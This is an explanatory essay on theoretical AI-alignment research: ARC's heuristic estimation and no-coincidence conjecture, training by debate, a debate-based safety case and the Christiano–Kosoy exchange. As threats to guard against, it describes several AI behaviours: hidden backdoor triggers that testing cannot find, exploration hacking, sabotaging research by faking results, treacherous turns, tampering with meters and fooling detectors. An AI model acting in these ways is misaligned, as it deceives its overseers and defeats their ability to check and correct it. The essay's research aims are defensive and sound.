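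An AI with a hidden trigger like the one described earlier, set off by a secret 128-bit seed, wouldn't even need to recognise tests. A tester who tried a billion random seeds every second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the trigger. The kind of hardness that cryptographers rely on to keep secrets from attackers would hide the AI's behaviour from its testers.

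## Attempts to state conjectures about what networks compute

Random testing will almost never find a hidden trigger, and a proof about a network's weights has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. ARC, the research group that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for a method between the two that would estimate from the weights how often a network would do something catastrophic, using assumptions that are usually right but unproven. A new argument could overturn the estimate.

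### Estimates that presume independence

Number theorists already reason this way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many there should be up to a given number. A number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. If whether *x* is prime were independent of whether *x* + 2 is, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *x*)². Adding this up for every *x* to 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs.

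The two events are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, it is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime above 3 is never a multiple of 3, so *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which cuts its chance by a quarter. With similar corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes, the estimate rises by about 32% in total, to roughly 440,400 pairs. The actual number is 440,312.

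The same reasoning can fail. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues call the assumption behind these estimates the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out how they are related. The *heuristic arguments* they study combine this presumption with ordinary deduction. Applied to a network, the presumption implies that the small unexplained errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs mostly cancel out.

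Christiano and colleagues want a program that evaluates heuristic arguments the way a proof checker evaluates proofs. Given a quantity and a set of arguments about it, the program would return its best estimate of the quantity. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when bits *a* and *b* are both 1 and bits *b* and *c* are both 1. If the bits are random, each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1, so the presumption of independence gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. Adding the argument that both pairs contain *b* should raise the estimate to the correct value, 1/8, and repeating that argument should not change it.

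The 2022 paper lists six properties that such a program should have, and Christiano and colleagues know of no program that has them all. Their best attempt sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. A valid argument can by chance make an estimate less accurate, so anyone who chooses which arguments to present, such as a misaligned AI, could mislead even an ideal program.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

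This approach also requires that the right arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they could not find a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents ARC's 2023 attempt to turn this idea into an exact statement about circuits.

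The circuits are *reversible*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits, using reversible gates that scramble a few bits at a time. The coincidence, called property P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

Suppose *n* is 10. About a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all the 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand would. The chance that none would is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

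The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program that takes a circuit and a string of advice and runs in polynomial time, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept, and the length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, and V can make some mistakes. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false.

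ARC discarded some simpler versions, including one in which the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could check this well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Sampling does not work for property P when *n* is large, because a typical circuit without the property violates it on only about one in 2ⁿ relevant inputs.

One inscrutable circuit would not refute the conjecture, since a verifier could have that circuit built in as an exception. A critic would have to show that every verifier fails, either by missing some circuits with the property or by accepting too many random ones. If NP = coNP and the property is rare, the conjecture is true, so refuting it without unproven assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP. A critic might more realistically refute it by assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography.

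*A computational no-coincidence principle* suggests that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Somebody could still propose a particular verifier, and critics could look for circuits that have the property but that the verifier never accepts. This would be much more manageable than proving the conjecture.

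Most of the evidence so far concerns whether the coincidence is as unlikely as it looks. The figure of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ assumes that random circuits behave like random shuffles. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) says it is wide open whether any efficient observer could tell the two apart. The conjecture requires only the weaker claim that the property is rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say this follows from a proof by Gay and colleagues that a random reversible circuit's outputs are nearly independent.

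Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version for neural networks. Using a standard approximation, they show that very wide random networks give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs if the function each neuron applies has an average output of zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. The coincidence in this version is that no input in a given set makes every output negative.

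Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because if the conjecture is false, every verifier misses some circuits, but training might almost never produce those circuits.

*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. One participant in the paper's discussion did not see why this assumption should be true. ARC has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, although it has said that it might lose faith that networks can be explained in the way it hopes if the conjecture were refuted.

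### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is that explanations exist, but it does not cover how to use them. In 2025 ARC's *Competing with sampling* set a more practical target. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *m* random inputs and average the results, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *m*. The *matching sampling principle* is the claim that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well in about the same time.

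In its first form, the principle states that for any architecture there is an estimator, and for any setting of the weights there is an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves. Given the weights and the explanation, for every *m* the estimator must:

1. take no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed for *m* runs of the network;
2. have a squared error no larger than the expected squared error from *m* random runs;
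3. be *mechanistic*.

In this version, the explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC gave the network a second input, called the context. The estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts, using the same explanation for all of them. A short explanation can't list a separate answer for every context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator computes its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, the estimator may count those outputs, but it needs a structural reason to conclude anything about the rest.

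Without the third condition, random sampling alone would satisfy the principle. Everything the principle adds therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", and nobody can refute the general principle until somebody defines that word. Researchers can still test the principle on particular problems where they agree about which methods count as mechanistic.

### Counting prime factors in two ways

An example from ARC shows how the two kinds of estimate differ. The question is what share of the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

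Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. The sampling estimate is 52%, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones.

A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that about half of all numbers are even cases, and that knowing the answer for one number doesn't help predict the answer for another. It counts the 520 known even cases and half of the remaining 1,073,740,824 numbers, which gives 50.000002%. Both methods use the same 1,000 results, but the mechanistic estimate barely changes from its initial 50%.

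The mechanistic estimate is probably much better here. A random sample of 1,000 typically misses the true share by about 1.6 percentage points. If the answers behave like independent coin tosses, the true share should be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%.

Mathematicians have proved that the share approaches one-half as the range grows, but not that the answers are independent. If some hidden pattern made 60% of the numbers in this range even cases, a sample would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50% until somebody supplied an argument describing the pattern. ARC accepts that individual heuristic arguments can be wrong, but claims that whenever one fails, a better argument explains why.

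### Cumulant propagation

The strongest result so far is about random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights, over inputs that follow a bell curve. Each layer of these networks multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each neuron. The method, *cumulant propagation*, computes a statistical summary of each layer's activity from the summary of the layer before it, without running any inputs through the network.

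The waterworks controller from earlier is a small example. Its acid dose is max(0, 2*x*) and its alkali dose is max(0, −*x*). Suppose *x* now follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A standard formula gives an average acid dose of 0.80 and an average alkali dose of 0.40, so the average total is 1.20.

Estimating the output of a further layer would also require the variance of the total dose. The two doses have variances of 1.36 and 0.34, but the variance of their total is only 1.07 because the controller never adds both chemicals at once. A summary that ignored this relationship between the two neurons would treat the doses as independent and pass a variance of 1.70 to the next layer.

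*Cumulants* extend means, variances and covariances to relationships among three or more quantities. For a bell curve, all the cumulants beyond the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. The algorithm chooses a maximum order *K* and then works as follows:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each table of weights, use an exact rule to convert the old cumulants into new ones.
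3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the new cumulants, keeping those up to order *K* and dropping nearly all the rest.
4. Report the mean at the output.

Dropping the rest adds little error in a wide random network because relationships among many different neurons are usually tiny. With *n* neurons in each layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*, so when *K* is 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to about an eighth.

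Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, their best algorithm needs about *n* times less computation than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The theorem covers neurons that apply polynomial functions, but the experiments mostly use ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

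Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output neuron in a network with four hidden layers would exceed a high threshold, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples would take. When an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, that many samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a typical error below 30% even for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000.

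ARC has also worked on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at tasks such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. They are further behind on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

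### The 2026 plan

Researchers want to estimate the probability of rare events so that they can train catastrophes out of a model before any occur. Suppose the waterworks AI poisons the aquifer only when three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of poisoning is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but ARC points out that in a case like this, estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million runs in total.

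But the conditions might be related. If they always occurred together, the AI would poison the aquifer on one input in a million, a trillion times more often than the estimate. An explanation of the AI would have to reveal this connection.

In 2026, one ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, set out a plan that starts during training. An algorithm would record structure as it forms in the network and turn the record into an explanation. An estimator would use this explanation to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe on realistic inputs, and developers would train the model to lower the predicted rate. Some parts of the plan are much further along than others.

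| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of a wide random network | Proved for a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, with supporting experiments for ReLU |
| Do the same for any trained network, given an explanation | Conjectured with some evidence, but "mechanistic" is undefined |
| Build the explanation during training | Conjectured, with partial progress on two-layer networks |
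| Handle real-world inputs | Simple cases look manageable, but there is no general statement |
| Train a model to lower the estimate | Small demonstration, with no general guarantee |
| Recognise good results produced for the wrong reasons | Not yet stated |
| Define what the AI should be aligned to | Not yet stated |

ARC's explanations are for algorithms to use, and ARC expects that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This distinguishes its work from most research on interpreting networks, including Gross and colleagues' proofs.

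Real inputs cause a different problem, since no analysis of a model's weights can show how often its users ask for homework help. The ARC researcher is willing to estimate this from samples because the world's data, unless somebody has deliberately poisoned it, has not been shaped to look good to people or even to fool them, as training may have shaped a model's weights.

The estimator also needs a way to identify catastrophic outcomes. ARC imagines a detector built from AI models that investigate each output, but a cleverer model might fool it. ARC's intended remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If researchers had an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, they could flag any case in which it reported none for a different reason. Developers would then train the model to avoid both detected catastrophes and flagged anomalies.

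The ARC researcher admits that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He cannot say how it would work, does not think anyone else at ARC can, and reports that work on it is mostly on hold.

The question of what to align an AI to, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda, is in a similar state. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, though the function could be far too slow to use in practice. He expects that ARC won't be able to test any method for supplying one for years. Until somebody fills both gaps, ARC has conjectures about estimating what networks do, but not the conjecture Kosoy demanded, which is that a particular algorithm is aligned.

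### Trained and obfuscated networks

Results about random networks may not carry over to trained ones, whose weights are no longer independent because training adjusts them all together to improve the same score. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a two-layer network if the second layer's weights can take any values, because the cumulants that the method drops may then be the largest. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on a different method for networks with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but it had not solved the problem.

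Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. The results for small language models are less encouraging. In the experiments in *Low probability estimation*, which used transformers with one to four layers, methods that examined the model's internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple random sampling did, but worse than cleverer forms of sampling.

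Training a model to lower an estimate adds another risk, because the model can lower it either by becoming safer or by acquiring behaviour that the estimator misses. The estimator therefore has to remain accurate throughout training, so the ARC researcher wants the estimator to gain new information whenever the model does. For example, if a model learned that a useful chemical destroys the ozone layer, that fact would also go into the explanation, and the estimator could take it into account.

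ARC hopes to treat a trained network as a typical product of a more complicated random process. For example, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce AlphaZero, a system that learned to play those games without human examples. Rerunning the training would be very slow, so the explanation might also need longer programs that produce the network faster. The researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

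Obfuscated weights are a more basic obstacle, and ARC replies that one must watch the structure form. In the earlier example of the AI with a secret seed, no efficient inspection of the finished system could reveal whether the seed existed, but someone who watched the builder use it would know.

ARC states a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the time, and produces an explanation good enough for the estimator. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

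This would help only people who can observe the whole of training. Someone who downloads a finished network has no record of its training, and a developer who starts from another company's network would need that company's record too. Hidden structure could also come from the training data. If a network copied an obfuscated program from its data, the record would show when the network acquired the program but might not show what the program does.

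## Theorems about training by debate, and their assumptions

Another approach changes what training rewards, without explaining the weights. In *debate*, two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. If honest argument is the best way to win, training should favour honesty even on questions that the judge could not answer alone. The theorems concern what ideal players could achieve. To apply them to a real AI, developers would also have to show that training produces such players.

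### What perfect debaters could show a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a simple game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

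One of their examples is counting primes. There are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Suppose an AI called Alice says there are 82,026. She must also give counts for the two halves of the range that add up to her total. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of hers is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

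Irving and colleagues state the general result for the class PSPACE. It contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Each of these problems can be turned into a game in which the first player has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. If both sides play perfectly, a single game reveals the answer, and a fast judge can tell who won. Similarly, a novice at Go can learn which of two experts is probably stronger by counting the score at the end of one game. A judge who can only check one AI's proposed solution is limited to NP, which includes the problem of setting the valves but probably not everything in PSPACE.

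The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to look at a number of places in the transcript proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, that logarithm is about 20.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" because they do not expect real AIs to play perfectly. Their one experiment used a classifier that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AIs chose the pixels.

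### Flaws that neither side can find

In the example with primes, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. He can work this out for a million numbers, but not for a range of 300-digit numbers. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the difficulty also arises in ordinary arguments. When they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

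Factoring provides an example. If *N* is an odd prime, 2^(*N* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing that its factors are 3 and 5. Now let *N* be the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Alice claims that *N* is prime, splits the range of possible factors in two, and says that neither half contains one. Bob can use this test to show quickly that she is wrong. But if he could always tell which half her claim was wrong about, he could factor *N*, which cryptographers assume is hard.

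Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. In each round Bob picks which half of the remaining steps to challenge, and after ten rounds the judge checks the one step left. Bob can only guess, so on average he reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024, and Alice wins the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error, the judge would need about 3,070 debates, which is about three times as many checks as reading every step once. Bob could object that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

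Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right but has only an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Some of the subclaims will be false, and the debater can use them to defend the answer. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, essentially the only conclusions the judge can trust are those that could be verified with that much computing power.

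*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) tries to reduce the work required of the honest side. It describes debates that an honest AI can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Splitting the argument up avoids writing it all out, but makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

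### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express uncertainty instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, makes and defends a claim. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities. The game has *d* levels and uses a number ρ, fixed in advance, that sets how fragile Alice's arguments may be:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw turns Bob's probability into "true" or "false", and Alice earns 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) if the result matches her answer.
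2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim above it would then be true.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. "About right" earns nothing.
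5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with stakes ρ times as high. At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She can therefore profit only by predicting the direction of an error in his probabilities.

In the argument with 1,024 steps, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that each half is equally likely to contain the flaw. By the time the debate reaches a single step, he gives that step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

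If Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim, Bob has two options. He can give sensible probabilities for the subclaims, which contradict his first estimate and earn Alice a reward. Or he can carry the error down to the next level, where he faces the same choice at higher stakes, until a human judgement exposes the error.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is stable enough, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice uses, honest or not, there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to

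(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does enough computing. Alice therefore does best by being right. From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a result about equilibrium, the situation in which Alice cannot gain by changing her strategy, given that Bob will respond as well as he can. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can complete, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly at any approximate equilibrium.

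An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error after joining the project, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### What stability excludes

An argument is ρ-*stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × *e* of changing. In an example adapted from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 400 out of 600 studies find that a filter removes lead. Overturning 100 of the 400 would eliminate the majority. If Bob says that a random 100 of them are wrong, he gives each only a 25% chance of being wrong but rejects the conclusion completely, so ρ is 4.

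A proof in which every step is necessary is much more fragile. With 1,024 steps, Bob can doubt each one by less than 0.1% and still reject the conclusion completely, so ρ is 1,024. Splitting the proof in half ten times reduces ρ to 2 at each level, but Alice's guaranteed payoff is then only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to tell honesty from dishonesty, about as many as the proof has steps.

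Stability is therefore a matter of degree. Any argument with *q* subclaims is at least *q*-stable, since the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than *q*, as it can be when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence. If ρ is set low, a fragile but honest proof loses along with the obfuscated ones, because the protocol cannot distinguish them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims and debate to check the rest.

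The other conditions are also demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a guarantee of 95% accuracy requires that Alice can complete a stable argument on all but about one question in 25,600. Bob's computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is a constant in the theory, but it is about 11 billion for ten subclaims.

The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him by a process similar to training, but each step needs the true answers to the questions, so nobody could run the process on the questions we need debate for.

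### From the theorem to a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else developers would have to show. The paper, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a paper and is then reset. Developers use debates to assess each of its actions and regularly retrain it on the outcomes.

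The argument has four main claims: training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, an AI at that equilibrium rarely makes mistakes, the error rate stays low during use, and a few errors cannot cause serious harm. The theorem mainly supports the second claim. The table lists the premises that need other evidence.

| Premise | What would refute it | Whether it is precise enough |
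|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A debater that earns clearly more against the same opponent | Yes, once somebody sets the margin |
| The AI has not avoided strategies that would earn more | A highly rewarded strategy that it could have tried but did not | Partly, because "could have tried" has no agreed test |
| Most relevant questions have stable arguments | A fair sample of questions without them | Partly, because nobody has specified the questions |
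| Judges make few systematic errors | Wrong verdicts on questions with known answers | Not yet, because nobody knows how few is enough |
| The error rate stays below ε during use | A measured rate above ε | Yes, but it is hard to measure when nobody knows the answers |
| A few errors cannot cause serious harm | A test team that does serious harm with that many errors | Partly, because it depends on which harms count |

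The second premise concerns *exploration hacking*, in which an AI avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues think this is easier to define than scheming, because it depends only on whether the AI is giving up reward. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the debaters were not holding back. They admit they have no reliable method, and they give no evidence for their assumption that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle on the wrong equilibrium.

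Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases will not. In practice, an AI that imitates human judges would give many of the verdicts, so developers must also show that it imitates them faithfully. Some errors may also come from the structure of the debate. A debater could use "safe water" to mean free of lead in one subclaim and within the pH limits in another, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice the change in meaning. Some older protocols catch this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, but prover-estimator debate does not.

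### Errors during use

Retraining during use handles gradual changes in the questions the AI receives. If one decision can do at most *c* of damage and retraining happens every *k* decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit on total damage over *T* decisions that is proportional to

*c* × *k* × √*T* + *c* × ε′ × *T*,

where ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. The first term becomes negligible per decision as *T* grows, but the second does not. With an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions could include a thousand errors, each as harmful as possible.

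The sketch therefore needs a setting where it takes many errors to cause harm. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, sabotage is possible in about one run in nine million. But an AI that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the hundredth would have the same average error rate and could sabotage 1% of its papers. To guard against this, developers would have to retrain often enough to interrupt a bad run, and test each finished paper in several further debates.

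The argument fails where one mistake can be disastrous, as when an AI controls the chemicals at a waterworks, because retraining the AI after it has poisoned the aquifer is too late. UK AISI's list of open problems includes keeping the error rate at ε during use and limiting what an AI can do when it errs.

### Whether training finds honest play

Buhl and colleagues' evidence on convergence is weak. Algorithms can quickly find the equilibrium of games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that. UK AISI asks whether learning theory could be used to detect that training has stopped at only a local optimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee convergence to honest play.

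Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The models started from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and larger AI models judged the final subclaims. In each of up to 100 rounds of training, Guan and Hou updated Bob to make his probabilities more accurate, and every fifth round they updated Alice to increase her reward.

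Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour hardly changed, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because all the models were small and the debates were shallow. They also trained Bob to match the judges' labels, whereas the theorem assumes he is trying to win the game. The results show that convergence is not automatic, but they leave open what competent players would do. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments.

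Buhl and colleagues report that, in other experiments, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a passage only the debaters could read. The same benefit has not appeared when judges had all or nearly all of the debaters' information, which is closer to the problem of judging an AI whose advantage over people is better reasoning. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

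### From correct answers to alignment

Even if every premise held, the theorem would show that an AI gives correct answers, not that it tries to do what its user wants. An AI at the waterworks might correctly say which plan would remove the lead, then follow a different plan when it controlled the pumps. Some people argue that truthfulness is enough because a user can ask a truthful AI what the right thing to do is, but Julian Michael rejects this argument in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

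Buhl and colleagues' sketch deals with this by requiring a debate over whether each action is the right next step. Judges can decide this only if they know what "right" means, so the sketch limits the AI to research questions that involve no value judgements.

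## Whether evidence without a theorem or conjecture can suffice

Developers already train and release AI systems without a theorem showing that the systems are aligned, relying instead on tests, monitoring and informal argument. Christiano and Kosoy disagreed in 2017 about whether these could ever be enough.

### Particular reasons to worry

Their exchange arose from another participant's complaint that nobody knew what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was. Researchers might therefore discover their failure only after a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it can gain by defecting. Taylor replied that researchers would at least notice if they never managed to make the idea precise.

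Christiano went further. He thought that people fear powerful AI for particular reasons, such as the treacherous turn, which arguments can address. If none of these reasons applied to a system, nobody would need to worry about it. He agreed that the possibility of a treacherous turn makes some informal analysis unreliable, but he thought people could still rule one out informally, most likely by tracking what the system was optimising and making sure that nothing had skilfully shaped the evidence to mislead them.

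Suppose the head of the waterworks judges her AI by its meter readings. If training rewarded clean readings, they are poor evidence of clean water, because an AI could also get them by adjusting the meters. Suppose instead that she sends tap water to a laboratory in another town, whose results were not used in training and cannot be influenced by the AI. Clean results are then good evidence of clean water, and she doesn't need a theory of intelligence to understand why. The weak point is the assumption that the AI cannot influence the laboratory, since a clever AI might find a way she has not thought of.

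Kosoy's reason for wanting mathematics applies to claims of this kind, since nobody can list everything a cleverer system might do. She allowed one exception, for an AI that runs entirely in encrypted form with the key far away. People can reasonably call such an AI safe for as long as it stays encrypted, but she thought it unlikely that it could also protect anyone from malicious AI.

Christiano's own example was a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates an intelligent person. If its intelligence comes only from imitation, and the person is trustworthy, there is no obvious reason for it to pursue inhuman goals. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system, let alone one that could compete with the best reinforcement learning.

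Kosoy replied that a system like this would be "merely" human. One could imagine using simulated brains, run at enormous speed, to take over the world, but people do not usually mean that by solving alignment. The more the designers relied on learning instead of faithful copying, the more she would worry that the system had subtly distorted the person's values. Learning would also be a second source of intelligence, so Christiano's condition would no longer hold. And an AI that defends people against other AIs has to acquire and protect resources, which is one of the behaviours people fear.

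Deep learning has since made the example less useful. Language models start by imitating human writing, but developers now train the most capable ones further by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever succeeds, so imitation is no longer the only source of their abilities. This doesn't affect Christiano's general point, because an argument about what training rewarded can still remove a particular reason for concern.

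### Looking for a story of failure

In 2021 Christiano described how he looked for an alignment method. His aim was to avoid *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, however the facts about neural networks turn out. He worked in a loop:

1. Propose a training algorithm that might avoid egregious misalignment and still produce a competitive AI.
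2. Look for a plausible story in which it fails.
3. Add detail to the story, and drop it if it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the algorithm and start again.

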